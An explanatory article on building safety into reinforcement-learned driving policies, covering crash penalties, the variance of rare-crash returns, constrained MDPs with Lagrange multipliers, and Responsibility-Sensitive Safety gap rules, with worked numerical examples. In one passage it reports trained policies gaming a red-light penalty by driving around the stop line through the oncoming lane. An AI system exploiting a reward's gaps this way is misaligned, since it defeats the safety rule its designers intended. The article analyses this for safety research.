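# Safety constraints on learned driving policies: crash penalties, hard constraints and probabilistic guarantees from model checking

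## What is a learned driving policy, and where can safety be built into it?

A driving policy is the rule an automated car uses to pick its next action, such as braking or starting a turn, based on what it knows of its surroundings. Engineers can write this rule by hand, but *Safe, Multi-Agent, Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2016) argues that traffic produces too many situations for that and that a hand-written rule will probably be too simple. A learned driving policy is usually a neural network, a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers that are set by training. One way to train it is reinforcement learning, which is trial and error guided by a score and needs no recorded examples of the right action. The main alternative, imitation learning, trains the network to copy recorded human driving.

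The method has reached public roads. Waymo trains its driverless cars partly through reinforcement learning in simulation, according to its *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025). Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) reports that those cars have driven more than 200 million miles without a human driver.

A driving policy learned by trial and error has no guaranteed limit on how often it will crash. Researchers have tried to reduce crashes by deducting points for them during training and by forbidding dangerous actions outright. Some have also used a model of the traffic to compute in advance which actions keep the chance of a crash below a chosen limit.

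### Learning from reward

At each step of reinforcement learning, the policy receives a state, a description of the current situation, and picks an action. The environment, meaning everything outside the policy, responds with a new state and a reward, which is a single number. An episode is a run of steps from a starting point to a natural end, such as a completed turn or a crash, and its return is the sum of its rewards. Traffic is uncertain, so the same policy gets different returns in different episodes. Training therefore aims to maximize the expected return, which is the average return over all possible episodes, each weighted by its probability.

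Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) provide a concrete example of these terms in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*. They train policies on a detailed map of Tartu, Estonia, and eventually want to run them on a real car there. The state includes the positions and speeds of up to 63 nearby objects, the positions of up to 200 nearby pieces of road, the car's own size and speed, and the next two waypoints on its route. At each step, which lasts a tenth of a second, the policy picks one of 7 accelerations and one of 13 steering angles. Episodes last 20 to 40 seconds.

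The reward in Tartu is 0.25 for every waypoint reached, plus small amounts for moving along and keeping to the lane. There are penalties for running a red light, accelerating or braking too hard, and hitting things. For a collision with another vehicle the reward is −C(1 + 0.1v), where v is the car's speed in metres per second and C is a number between 0 and 1. At 10 metres per second, the collision penalty is at most 2, equal to the reward for reaching eight waypoints. Sisask and colleagues draw C at random for each simulated car, so the traffic includes both careful and careless drivers.

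Whether an action is a good one depends mostly on what comes after it. Waiting at a junction earns nothing at that moment and may still be the best thing to do. The Q function captures this: Q(s, a) is the expected return from taking action a in state s and following the policy from then on. For the best possible policy, written with a star, it satisfies the Bellman equation:

Q\*(s, a) = E[ R(s, a) + γ · max Q\*(s′, a′) ]

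Here R is the immediate reward, s′ is the next state, the maximum is over the actions a′ available there, and E is the average over the possible next states. The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1, and a value below 1 makes later rewards count for less. An action is worth its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best action that can follow.

The Q-learning algorithm turns this equation into a training method. It starts with arbitrary guesses for Q. After every step, it moves the guess for the action just taken slightly towards the reward received plus the discounted value of the highest guess for the next state. In a small problem, the guesses can be stored in a table with one entry for each pair of state and action. A real traffic scene has far too many states for a table, so a neural network estimates Q instead.

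The algorithm also has to try actions that currently look bad, since some of its guesses will be wrong. This is called exploration. A common method is ε-greedy, in which the algorithm, with a small probability ε, picks an action at random and otherwise picks the action with the highest Q.

### A car waiting to turn left

*Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Guarantees for Autonomous Driving* (Bouton, Karlsson and colleagues, 2019) studies a car that has to turn left at an intersection without traffic lights, while another car and a pedestrian move about. A much smaller version of this problem is enough to state the main ideas exactly. In it, a car waits to turn left, and the road it must cross is either "blocked" or "clear". The table gives the probability of each possible outcome of one step.

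| Road | Action | Crash | Otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked | Wait | 0 | The road clears (0.2) or stays blocked (0.8) |
| Blocked | Edge forward | 0.00005 | The road stays blocked (0.99995) |
| Blocked | Turn | 0.01 | The car completes the turn (0.99) |
| Clear | Turn | 0 | The car completes the turn (1) |

An episode starts with the road blocked and ends when the car completes the turn or crashes. Edging forward gains the car nothing, but the example includes it as an action with a tiny but nonzero risk.

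The table is a Markov decision process, or MDP: a set of states, a set of actions, and the probability of each next state given the current state and action. Reinforcement learning adds a reward. "Markov" means that the past makes no difference once the present state is known, so the road clears with probability 0.2 whether the car has waited one step or fifty. Real traffic may not work this way, and Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues doubted that other road users do. The term "traffic model" below means an MDP that describes how the car and other road users move and that is used to compute safety.

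A Q-learning algorithm learns which actions lead to high reward by trying them many times. It needs something that produces the next state and the reward after each action, but it doesn't need the table. Computing a crash probability exactly does require the table, or something like it.

### Why most training happens in simulation

Exploration alone is a strong reason to keep a half-trained policy off the street. Suppose Q-learning has already learned values that rank "wait" highest when the road is blocked, and it explores with ε = 0.1, so one decision in ten is random. With three actions, one decision in thirty is a random "turn" into a blocked road, and one in a hundred of those turns ends in a crash. That makes about one crash in 3,000 decisions. At one decision per second, the car would crash about once for every 50 minutes it spent facing a blocked road.

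The other difficulty is the amount of practice. *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, by Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues at Apple (2025), describes a simulator called Gigaflow. One training run covered 1.6 billion kilometres, or about 9,500 years of driving, in under ten days on a single machine with eight graphics processors. The group puts the cost at under $5 per million kilometres, which comes to less than $8,000 for the whole run. Training used only self-play, in which the same network controlled every car, cyclist and pedestrian and learned from the experience of all of them, without any recordings of human driving. The Tartu policies had less practice, though still 57 years of driving for one network design and 630 for another.

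Some projects have used real-world driving. The survey *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (2026) credits a single-camera lane-following system as the first successful use of deep reinforcement learning in real-world driving. It also lists a Waymo system that combined imitation and reinforcement learning on more than 100,000 miles of real-world data, which is far less driving than Gigaflow used.

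Even a large fleet rarely encounters the situations that matter most for safety, such as Waymo's example of a vehicle suddenly cutting across three lanes of a freeway. Developers can produce these situations on demand in a simulator and make them more common than they are in real life. PlusAI, which builds self-driving trucks, describes in *Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instructing, for example, 60% of the simulated drivers to attempt a lane change at the same time.

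For this to work, the simulated traffic has to react to the learning car. If a simulator only replays recorded traffic, the other cars follow their recorded paths whatever the learning car does, so the policy cannot learn what its own braking or swerving would have caused. Waymo therefore uses closed-loop simulation, in which the surrounding cars respond. A policy trained this way may still behave differently on real streets. The 2026 survey lists this gap between simulation and reality among the field's problems, and Waymo, which simulates billions of miles, still holds that nothing can replace miles driven with no human in the car.

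### An average and a limit

Reinforcement learning maximises an average, while a safety requirement usually limits how often a bad event may happen. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues considered this mismatch one of the two main obstacles to using machine learning for driving, since learning optimises "an expectation over many instances".

Regulators tend to state the safety requirement in words rather than as a number. UN News (2026) reports that new international rules require a manufacturer to demonstrate that its automated driving system poses "no unreasonable risk". According to the law firm Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a draft UN regulation on such systems prescribes no single performance figure. The draft relies instead on a "safety case", a structured argument from evidence that the vehicle is safe enough to sell.

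A computation needs a more precise requirement. For the left turn, the car must complete the turn without crashing first, and the probability of a crash must be at most 0.0001, or 1 in 10,000 turns. Every episode in the example ends in either a completed turn or a crash, so this is the same as completing the turn safely with probability at least 0.9999. Bouton and colleagues also set their threshold at 0.9999. This figure is convenient for illustration but would be a poor standard for a real car. At ten such turns a day, a car exactly at the limit would crash about once in 1,000 days.

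The table compares the average and the limit for three policies for the waiting car. The patient policy waits until the road is clear and then turns. The road clears with probability 0.2 per step, so the car waits five steps on average and needs one more for the turn. The second policy edges forward once and then follows the patient policy. The hasty policy turns at once. A completed turn gives a reward of 1, each step carries a penalty of 0.01, and there is no discounting. The last two columns give the expected return when the crash penalty is 1 and when it is 10.

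| Policy | Average steps | Crash probability | Return, crash costs 1 | Return, crash costs 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient | 6 | 0 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| Edge once, then patient | 7 | 0.00005 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| Hasty | 1 | 0.01 | 0.97 | 0.88 |

The hasty policy's return of 0.97, for instance, is 0.99 × 1 for completed turns, minus 0.01 × 1 for crashes, minus 0.01 for the single step. The hasty policy has the highest return of the three when the crash penalty is 1 and the lowest when it is 10. Its crash probability is 1 in 100 under both penalties, a hundred times the limit. The other two policies meet the limit under both penalties, with crash probabilities of zero and 1 in 20,000.

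So the expected return combines crashes and lost time in one number, and the designer chooses how much a crash counts relative to lost time. The limit applies only to crashes and does not depend on the rewards. It also does not rank the policies that meet it, so a slow one is as acceptable as a fast one. The two can be used together. Bouton and colleagues describe their method as first finding the policies that satisfy the requirement, then searching those for the one with the highest return. Of the three policies above, the limit rules out the hasty one, and the patient one has the higher return of the remaining two.

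### Where safety can enter

Designers can build safety into the reward, into a rule outside the learned part, or into a check of the finished policy.

A reward designed for safety includes a penalty, a negative reward given during training for an unsafe event such as a crash. Cusumano-Towner et al. and Sisask et al. both train policies with such penalties and with rewards for making progress.

A rule outside the learned part can act as a hard constraint, which prevents the policy from choosing certain actions regardless of their expected reward. A program that blocks or replaces unsafe actions this way is called a shield. PlusAI's Guardrails layer checks several candidate paths for collisions before the truck takes one. Bouton and colleagues let their policy choose only among actions that meet a probability limit computed on a traffic model.

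Engineers check the finished policy before it drives on real roads, either by testing the trained network or by trying to prove mathematically that it has some property. Waymo puts an improved version of its driving software on the road only after its safety framework "confirms the absence of unreasonable risk".

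## Why can a penalty for crashing fail to prevent crashes?

A crash penalty lowers the expected return of a risky policy by the size of the penalty times the probability of a crash. If taking the risk gains more reward than that, the risky policy still has the higher expected return, and training moves towards it.

In the left-turn example, a completed turn earns 1, each step subtracts 0.01, and the penalty for a crash is r. The patient policy's expected return is 0.94 whatever r is, and the hasty policy's is 0.98 − 0.01r. They are equal at r = 4. If r is smaller, the best policy is to turn into the blocked road, and a better learning algorithm will only find that policy sooner.

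Rarer crashes need larger penalties. Suppose that turning into the blocked road led to a crash only once in 10,000 times. The hasty policy's return would then be 0.9899 − 0.0001r, and the break-even penalty would be 499. In general, turning at once saves five steps of waiting, worth 0.05. With probability q it also replaces a reward of 1 with a loss of r. The break-even penalty is therefore

r = 0.05/q − 1

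If a designer sets r = 100, the policy takes the turn unless the crash probability is above about 1 in 2,000, which is five times the limit of 1 in 10,000.

The break-even penalty also depends on the traffic. If the road cleared with probability 0.02 per step instead of 0.2, the car would wait 50 steps on average, and turning at once would save 0.5. The penalty needed at a crash probability of 1 in 10,000 would then rise from 499 to 4,999, even though the safety limit stayed the same. A designer can look for a suitable value by training with several penalties and counting crashes, as Bouton and colleagues did in 2019.

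Designers can also shrink the gain from taking a risk. In Gigaflow, Cusumano-Towner and colleagues kept red lights to ten seconds or less during training, because a long wait would give the policy an incentive to run the light. They also applied a small penalty at each step except when the car was stationary, which made the cars more likely to wait.

### Why rare crashes are hard to learn from

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues described the problem in general terms in 2016. Suppose an episode has a return of −r if it ends in an accident and between −1 and 1 otherwise. In an overtaking manoeuvre, for example, a smooth pass might earn close to 1 and staying behind the slow car less than zero. Accidents with probability p contribute −pr to the expected return. When p is much smaller than 1/r, this contribution is negligible, and training may settle on a policy that completes more manoeuvres but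 occasionally crashes. To keep the accident probability down to p, the designer must make r much larger than 1/p. In the group's own example, p is 10⁻⁹, so the penalty must be far above a billion.

In the turn example, a penalty of 499 was enough even though 1/p was 10,000, because only 0.05 of reward was at stake. The 2016 rule covers cases where the whole range of rewards may be at stake.

Large penalties make learning harder because they make returns erratic. The usual measure of this is the variance, the average squared distance of the return from its mean. The square root of the variance is the standard deviation. The paper's Lemma 3 gives a lower bound on the variance of the return R:

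Var[R] ≥ pr² − (pr + 1 − p)²

The proof takes three steps:

1. The variance equals the mean of R² minus the square of the mean of R.
2. With probability p, R² equals r², and otherwise it is at least zero. The mean of R² is therefore at least pr².
3. Accidents contribute −pr to the mean of R, and all other episodes together contribute something between −(1 − p) and 1 − p. The mean of R is therefore no further from zero than pr + 1 − p, and subtracting the square of that gives the bound.

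When p is small and r is at least 1/p, the first term dominates and the variance is about pr².

If p = 0.0001 and r = 10,000, then pr² is 10,000, the term to subtract is about 4, and the standard deviation is about 100, even though every episode without a crash has a return between −1 and 1. The average of n episodes has a typical error of 100/√n, so estimating the mean return to within 0.1 takes about a million episodes. Counting crashes gives the same figure. A million episodes contain about 100 crashes, and that count typically varies by about 10, or 10%. Crashes contribute −1 to the mean return, so a 10% error in the count changes the estimate by 0.1.

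When less is at stake, the penalty can be smaller, but the number of episodes needed stays the same. With 0.05 at stake and a penalty of about 500, the standard deviation is only 5, but the estimate must be more precise. Measuring the mean to within a tenth of the stake, or 0.005, again takes a million episodes.

This noise affects training. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues used a policy gradient method, in which the network gives each action a probability and the algorithm adjusts those probabilities after each batch of episodes. An episode's return determines how strongly the algorithm raises or lowers the probabilities of its actions. With r = 10,000, one crash weighs at least 10,000 times as much as an ordinary episode, and it counts against every action in the episode, including harmless ones. A standard remedy is to subtract a baseline, an estimate of the usual return, and learn only from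 the difference. The group argued that this would not be enough because the baseline has to be estimated from the same erratic returns.

The algorithm also has to see a crash before the penalty can have any effect. If each episode has probability p of a crash, the first crash takes 1/p episodes on average, or 10,000 for p = 0.0001. Even after 10,000 episodes, there is a 37% chance that no crash has happened yet. Until one does, nothing in the data shows that the policy is dangerous, and increasing the penalty has no effect. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues treated 1/p as a minimum for any algorithm that learns by maximising expected return, so they moved safety out of the learned part of their system.

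### How many crashes have published rewards tolerated?

Designers have mostly chosen penalties far below 1/p. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 19 publications on reinforcement learning for driving and examined ten of them closely, usually with help from the people who wrote them. Nine of the ten gave enough detail to calculate the return of a whole trip.

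The group first compared a trip in which the car drives well and then crashes halfway to its destination with one in which the car stays parked. The trip with the crash had the higher return under seven of the nine reward functions.

They then worked out how many crashes each reward function tolerates. They looked for the mix of completed trips and halfway crashes whose average return equals that of the parked car. If a share s of the trips succeeds at that point, there are s/(1 − s) completed trips for every crash. The crashed trip adds half a trip length, so the distance per crash is

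(s/(1 − s) + 0.5) × trip length

To relate this to the 1/p argument, suppose arriving earns 1, crashing loses r and staying parked earns 0. Driving and parking then earn the same on average when the car completes r trips for every crash. With r = 10 and trips of 10 kilometres, driving earns more than parking as long as the car goes more than 105 kilometres between crashes. Drivers in the United States average about 829,000 kilometres per police-reported crash, according to a figure cited by Cusumano-Towner and colleagues. The penalty would have to be about 83,000 for driving to earn more than parking only when the car exceeds that distance.

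Under even the strictest of the nine published rewards, a policy could crash 2,000 times as often as a drunk American aged 16 or 17 and still count as acceptable. Knox and colleagues estimated the drunk teenager's crash rate by multiplying the rate for that age group by 37. One of the nine rewards came from a racing game, and they said that real-world standards should not apply to it.

These figures describe the point at which driving stops earning more than parking. They do not predict how often a trained policy will crash, because a policy with fewer crashes still earns more. The Tartu reward of Sisask and colleagues is an example. On a route with eight waypoints, at the highest collision setting and ignoring the small terms in the reward, completing the route earns 2. Crashing halfway at 10 metres per second earns 1 for the first four waypoints and loses 2, for a total of −1. A parked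 car gets 0, so driving breaks even with parking at two crashes for every completed route. The trained policies crashed much less often than that. On three sets of test routes in the CARLA driving simulator, one of the two networks had 15 collisions with vehicles and 1 with a pedestrian, and other cars caused several of these collisions.

A policy crashes often at the start of training, which is a practical reason to keep penalties low. A heavy penalty at that stage can teach the policy that driving earns less reward than staying still, and it may then stop moving altogether. Knox and colleagues suggested starting from a policy that already drives reasonably well, or starting with a light penalty and raising it to its proper value as the policy improves. In the work they reviewed, all eight groups that described their design process had adjusted the reward by trial and error until the car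 drove acceptably.

Sparse crash penalties, which apply only at the moment of a crash, are still in use. *DriveVLM-RL* (Huang, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) gives the car a score between 0 and 1 at each step and replaces it with a large negative constant when the car hits something. The paper compares this method with 11 others in the CARLA simulator, and two of those show opposite ways a penalty can fail. One gave −1 for a collision and 0 for everything else, so a parked car earned the highest possible return. On the test routes, the trained car averaged 0.45 kilometres per hour, covered about a metre and a half, and completed none of them. Another method combined a collision penalty with rewards for speed, lane position and smooth steering. Its car was the fastest of all, at 24 kilometres per hour, and crashed on half the routes.

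### Can training find the right penalty by itself?

The right penalty depends on the traffic and on the rest of the reward, so the training algorithm could adjust it. This requires stating the safety limit separately from the reward. A constrained MDP does this by adding a cost to an MDP and limiting the expected total of that cost. If the cost is 1 for a crash and 0 otherwise, the expected total cost C(π) of a policy π is its crash probability. The task is then to maximise J(π), the expected return without any crash penalty, while keeping C(π) ≤ d, where d is the limit.

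A common way to solve this introduces a Lagrange multiplier, written μ here, which puts a price on breaking the limit:

minimise over μ ≥ 0 the maximum over π of J(π) − μ(C(π) − d)

Training alternates between two steps. It improves the policy for the current μ, and then it updates μ with a step size η:

μ ← max(0, μ + η(C(π) − d))

The multiplier rises while the policy crashes too often and falls while the policy is safer than it needs to be.

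For any fixed μ, the term μd is constant, so it does not affect which policy is best. The remaining expression, J(π) − μC(π), is the expected return with a crash penalty of μ. The method is therefore still penalty training, but it learns the size of the penalty. This is convenient because the designer chooses a crash probability rather than a penalty, and the penalty adapts when the traffic in the simulator changes.

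In the turn example, suppose the limit on the crash probability is 0.0001, μ starts at 0 and η is 1. Suppose also that the algorithm always finds the best policy for the current μ and uses its exact crash probability. Until μ reaches 4, the best policy is to turn at once. Its crash probability is 0.01, so each update raises μ by 0.0099, and reaching 4 takes about 400 updates. If the policy drives 100 episodes between updates, it crashes about 400 times before it first learns to wait.

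Once μ is above 4, the policy waits and no longer crashes, so μ falls by 0.0001 per update. When μ drops below 4, the policy turns hasty for one update, which pushes μ back up. The cycle takes about 100 updates, and the crash probability averaged over a cycle is 0.0001, exactly the limit. But at any given moment the policy's crash probability is either zero or 1 in 100, and if training stops while the policy is hasty, the engineer is left with the one that crashes.

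A smaller step size η shrinks the swings in μ, but the policy still turns at once for about one update in 100, so the average stays the same. The exact solution of the constrained problem is also a mixture, in which the car turns at once in one episode out of 100 and waits in the other 99. This mixture earns slightly more reward than always waiting. It satisfies the constraint because the limit applies to the average over all episodes, but a passenger in an episode where the car turns at once faces a risk 100 times the limit.

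The algorithm does not know C(π) and has to estimate it from episodes, which brings back the 1/p problem. Suppose the true crash probability equals the limit, 1 in 10,000, and each update uses 100 episodes. About 99% of the batches contain no crash and give an estimate of zero. Nearly all the others contain one crash and give an estimate 100 times the limit. The multiplier can therefore adjust to the crash probability only slowly. Even then, the limit holds only on average and near the end of training, and is not guaranteed for the policies used earlier in training.

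### Can the algorithm learn from something more common than a crash?

The 1/p argument assumes that the algorithm learns about danger only from crashes and that crashes are as rare in training as in use. A designer can change either condition.

Near misses are one source of extra information. Suppose turning into the blocked road leads to a crash once in 10,000 times and to emergency braking once in 100. A penalty of about 5 for each emergency braking cancels the 0.05 gained by not waiting. The standard deviation of the return is then about 0.5 instead of 5, so measuring the mean to within 0.005 takes 10,000 episodes instead of a million.

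Training a policy to reduce near misses reduces crashes only to the extent that the two go together. A policy might learn to avoid emergency braking without crashing any less often. Near misses are also hard to define well. Huang and colleagues point out that a measure based on distance can barely distinguish a pedestrian standing on the pavement from one stepping into the road.

Their solution uses vision-language models, neural networks trained on both images and text. One such model scores an overhead view of the scene by how closely it matches the sentence "The road is clear with no car accidents", compared with a sentence about two cars having collided. When an object detector finds a pedestrian, a cyclist or another vulnerable road user, a larger model takes the last few camera frames and describes the danger in words, which the system turns into a second score. The two scores together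 set a target speed, and the car earns more reward the closer it keeps to that speed. The models are used only to produce the reward, so the trained policy drives without them.

The group tested how much this dense signal achieves alone by setting the crash penalty to zero. The policy trained without the penalty completed 50% of the test routes, compared with 57% for the policy trained with it, a gap smaller than the variation between training runs. Both averaged 0.20 collisions per route. Some deterrent remained without the penalty, because hitting another vehicle still ended the episode and with it the chance of further reward. Hitting a pedestrian, cyclist or motorcyclist carried no penalty and did not end the episode. The policy hit them about 476 times during training, compared with 556 and 608 times for the two other methods in the test. The policy learned some caution from the dense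 signal, but one collision in five routes is still far more than 1 in 10,000.

Extra reward terms can also make the policy behave in ways the designer doesn't want. Knox and colleagues found that at least 13 of the 19 publications rewarded or penalised behaviour that is only correlated with good driving. A penalty for changing lanes, for instance, discourages the car from moving away from an unpredictable pedestrian. Some ways of adding such terms can speed up learning and provably leave the best policies unchanged, so they cannot correct a crash penalty that is too small.

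Sisask and colleagues' simulator penalised a car for crossing the stop line at a red light, but the line covered only the lane entering the junction. Some cars learned to drive around it through the oncoming lane. About 16% of the 110 red-light violations the group inspected were of this kind. In most of the others, the car had already passed the line when the light changed.

The alternative is to make crashes more common in training. In importance sampling, a simulator produces crashes k times as often as real traffic does, and the algorithm gives each one a weight of 1/k. Crashes still contribute kp × r/k = pr to the mean return, but their contribution to the variance falls from about pr² to kp × (r/k)² = pr²/k. With k = 100, the number of episodes needed again falls from a million to 10,000. Without the weights, the policy trains for traffic more dangerous than real traffic, which has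 much the same effect as multiplying the penalty by k.

Cusumano-Towner and colleagues used a looser version of this idea. Their algorithm discarded up to 80% of its experience, dropping the steps whose outcome was close to what the network had predicted, so that it trained more on surprising ones. They also made up to 5% of the simulated drivers occasionally fail to see other vehicles, and up to 10% brake sharply at random moments. Such methods can multiply only the dangers that the simulator can produce, because the frequency of any other kind of crash stays at zero whatever k is.

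### What does driving billions of kilometres change?

Since 2025 it has been possible, at least in simulation, to meet the 1/p requirement through sheer volume of training. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues trained the Gigaflow policy on 1.6 billion kilometres of simulated driving. In a long simulated test, it then averaged 17.5 years of driving between incidents (collisions or departures from the road). That is over 3 million kilometres, more than three times the average distance between police-reported crashes in the United States. They also cite a rate of one crash per 24,800 kilometres for human drivers in San Francisco.

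The number of episodes that seemed out of reach in 2016 is now affordable in a simulator. In the merging manoeuvre that Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues used as their main example, an episode covers about 400 metres. With their accident probability of one in a billion, seeing a single accident takes a billion episodes on average, or 400 million kilometres. At Gigaflow's cost of under $5 per million kilometres, this is less than $2,000. Seeing 100 accidents, enough to measure their frequency to within about a tenth, would cost less than $200,000. These sums cover one fixed policy, while training keeps changing the policy and needs fresh estimates each time. Driving a billion or more episodes on real roads remains out of reach, and would cause real accidents.

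The results also suggest that a penalty can often be much smaller than 1/p. Sisask and colleagues modelled their reward on Gigaflow's, with a collision penalty of at most 2 at 10 metres per second. They report that the better of their two policies matched Gigaflow fairly closely on collisions with vehicles and pedestrians, although it did far worse overall because it took wrong turns and broke traffic rules. The turn example helps to explain why. A penalty has to outweigh what the policy gains by taking the risk. In most traffic situations a skilled driver gains little or nothing from a manoeuvre that might end in a crash, so a small penalty is enough. A large penalty matters when the policy does gain from the risk, for example by avoiding a long wait at a busy junction. A low average crash rate does not show that the policy behaves well in such situations.

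The figure of 3 million kilometres also depends on favourable conditions. The same network drove every car in the test, and the group set all of them to put safety first and reduced the random errors in their movements. The policy crashed more often in Waymax, a simulator built on recorded real-world traffic, where it had 187 collisions in 44,097 short scenarios. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues examined each collision and judged that only five were avoidable and the policy's fault. Most of the others happened because simulated cars swerved into it or because the scenario began with a collision already under way. Each scenario covers less than 100 metres, so the five collisions amount to more than one every 900 kilometres. Short scenarios full of other road users are a poor guide to the rate in ordinary driving, but the gap between the two figures shows how much a crash rate depends on who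 else is on the road.

*SPACeR* (2025) warns that a policy trained only against copies of itself may behave unpredictably around human drivers and fail to coordinate with them safely. Including a little human data in training appears to help. In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026), policies trained on 100 maps caused a collision in 28.9% of tests against rule-based simulated drivers. Adding 30 minutes of recorded human driving reduced this to 16.8%.

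The same experiments show that the variety of the training matters as well as the distance. Without human data, the share of tests with an at-fault collision fell from 42.8% with 10 training maps to 3.2% with 10,000, but was 3.8% with 50,000, so the improvement had stopped. Gigaflow's 1.6 billion kilometres of driving all took place on eight maps, with 136 kilometres of road in total, and on stretched, skewed and mirrored versions of them. *TerraZero* (2026) lists this reliance on synthetic maps as one of Gigaflow's limitations. According to *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026), earlier self-play policies for driving all worked from lists of objects and their positions. A real car has to work these out from its sensors, and may get them wrong.

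When crashes become rare enough, very rare bugs in the simulator can account for most of the remaining collisions and road departures, as Cusumano-Towner and colleagues found. For example, the simulator recorded some cars as leaving the road because the map had gaps less than a millimetre wide. The group repeatedly watched videos of incidents, fixed the bugs and trained again. This method can find errors that produce false crashes, but it misses errors that hide a real danger, because those produce no incident to watch.

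## How do hard constraints outside the learned policy work?

With a hard constraint, the policy doesn't have to crash thousands of times to learn what to avoid. But whoever writes the constraint has to decide in advance what other drivers might do.

### Learned desires and an unlearned planner

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues proposed a design of this kind in 2016. They had concluded that a policy cannot learn safety from returns, because rare crashes make the returns too erratic. They split the driving policy into a neural network that outputs "desires" and a planner, which involves no learning, that turns the desires into a trajectory. The trajectory lists ten positions for the car, one for each tenth of a second.

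The desires consist of:

- a target speed
- a lateral position measured in lanes, so that 2 is the middle of the second lane and 2.5 is the line between the second and third
- a label for every other car nearby, which is "give way", "take way" or "offset" (stay clear of its path)

The planner gives each trajectory a cost that rises as it departs further from the desires. For the target speed, the cost is the sum of the squared differences between the target and actual speeds at each step. For a car labelled "give way", the learning car should reach the point where their paths cross at least 0.5 seconds after the other car. If the other car gets there after 0.3 seconds and the learning car after 0.5, the margin is 0.2 seconds, so the cost is the shortfall of 0.3.

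The planner adds up these costs with fixed weights and picks the trajectory with the lowest total cost among those that satisfy the hard constraints. For example, the trajectory must stay on the road, and it must not come close to another car's position at about the same moment. The network can influence everything else. "Give way" is a cost, which the planner may accept if the alternatives are worse, but no desire can make the planner choose a trajectory that leaves the road.

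The group tested the design on a double merge, where two streams of traffic join and some cars from each side have to cross to the other. The network learned from recorded human driving, then from self-play in a simulator. The group released videos but no crash counts, success rates or comparisons with other methods, and described the test as "a demonstration rather than a reproducible experiment".

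They also wrote that the design could "always ensure functional safety". That depends on accurate predictions, because the constraint keeps the car away from where the system expects other cars to be, and a driver who brakes without warning will be somewhere else. The planned trajectory also covers only one second. At 16 metres per second, the speed in the group's own example, a car that brakes at 8 m/s² needs two seconds to stop. Without a further condition on how the trajectory ends, it could satisfy both constraints and still leave the car unable to avoid a crash.

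### How much distance is enough?

A year later, the same three researchers replaced the single predicted path with a worst case. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, introduced a set of rules called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, or RSS. The simplest rule covers one car following another in the same lane. The gap is safe if the rear car can avoid a collision even when the front car suddenly brakes hard and the rear car reacts late. The smallest safe gap is

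d = max(0, v_r·ρ + ½·a·ρ² + (v_r + a·ρ)² / (2·b_min) − v_f² / (2·b_max))

where

- d is the distance from the front of the rear car to the back of the front car
- v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars
- ρ is the rear car's response time
- a is the most the rear car may accelerate during the response time
- b_min is the least the rear car will brake after that
- b_max is the hardest braking the rule assumes for the front car

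The first two terms are the distance the rear car covers before it responds. The third is the rear car's braking distance from the speed it has reached by then, and the last is the front car's braking distance. Comparing the two stopping points is enough, because in this worst case the gap is smallest either at the start or when both cars have stopped.

Suppose both cars travel at 15 m/s (54 km/h), the response time is 0.5 seconds and a is 2 m/s². The rear car brakes at 4 m/s² or more, and the front car at no more than 8 m/s². In the worst case, the rear car travels 7.75 metres and reaches 16 m/s before it responds, then needs another 32 metres to stop, while the front car stops in 14.1 metres. The smallest safe gap is therefore about 25.7 metres.

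A safe gap prevents a crash only if the car also responds correctly when the gap becomes too small. RSS allows it to accelerate by at most a during the response time, and then requires it to brake by at least b_min until the gap is safe again or the car has stopped. The proof that this works is an induction:

1. The rear car starts driving only when the gap is safe.
2. Any collision would have to come after a moment when the gap first became unsafe. At that moment the gap still equals d.
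3. From then on, the rear car makes the required response. By the definition of d, there is no collision before the gap is safe again or the car has stopped.
4. In either case, the situation is back to one that the earlier steps cover, and the argument repeats.

When many cars are nearby, each one sets an upper limit on the self-driving car's acceleration, and the lowest limit applies. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) later used KeYmaera X, a program that checks mathematical proofs about moving systems, to prove the rule for cars in the same lane.

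The proof assumes that the front car never brakes harder than b_max and never reverses. If the front car in the example braked at 10 m/s² instead of 8, its stopping distance would be 2.8 metres shorter, and a rear car that responded as slowly as the rule allows would hit it.

RSS has four other rules, which Mobileye's *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* states as common sense before formalising them. A car must not cut in recklessly, must not insist on its right of way, and must take care where visibility is limited. It must also avoid an accident whenever it can do so without causing another. This last rule can override traffic law, and the paper gives the example of swerving across a lane line to avoid an object that suddenly appears.

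RSS guarantees that the car will not cause a crash, as long as other drivers' mistakes stay within the assumed limits. It does not guarantee that the car will never be in one, because a car boxed in on a motorway can't stop its neighbours from driving into it. The rules don't depend on how the car picks its actions, so they can constrain a learned policy as well as a hand-written one. Mobileye's *Implementing the RSS Model* predicts that cars built this way would be responsible for accidents at a thousandth of the human rate, but it states this as a belief rather than a measured result.

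*SECRM-2D* (Shi, Smirnov and colleagues, 2024) built a similar rule into a learned controller. It rearranged the gap formula to give the highest speed at which the current gap is still safe, and the controller may not exceed that speed. The controller also may not change lanes if the gap to the car ahead or behind in the new lane would be too small. In simulated motorway driving, merging and emergency braking, it avoided crashes in both training and testing. Some earlier learned controllers crashed, including ones whose reward contained a safety term.

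The required gap depends heavily on the assumptions. With their settings (a response time of 0.1 seconds, a margin of 2 metres and two cars that brake equally hard), the formula requires a gap of only 3.5 metres at a steady 15 m/s, compared with 25.7 metres in the earlier example.

### Checking every place another car could be

Set-based prediction is more general than following-distance rules, which cover only some traffic situations. It computes every position that each other road user could occupy at each moment, given physical limits and some traffic rules, and then checks whether the car's planned path overlaps any of those positions.

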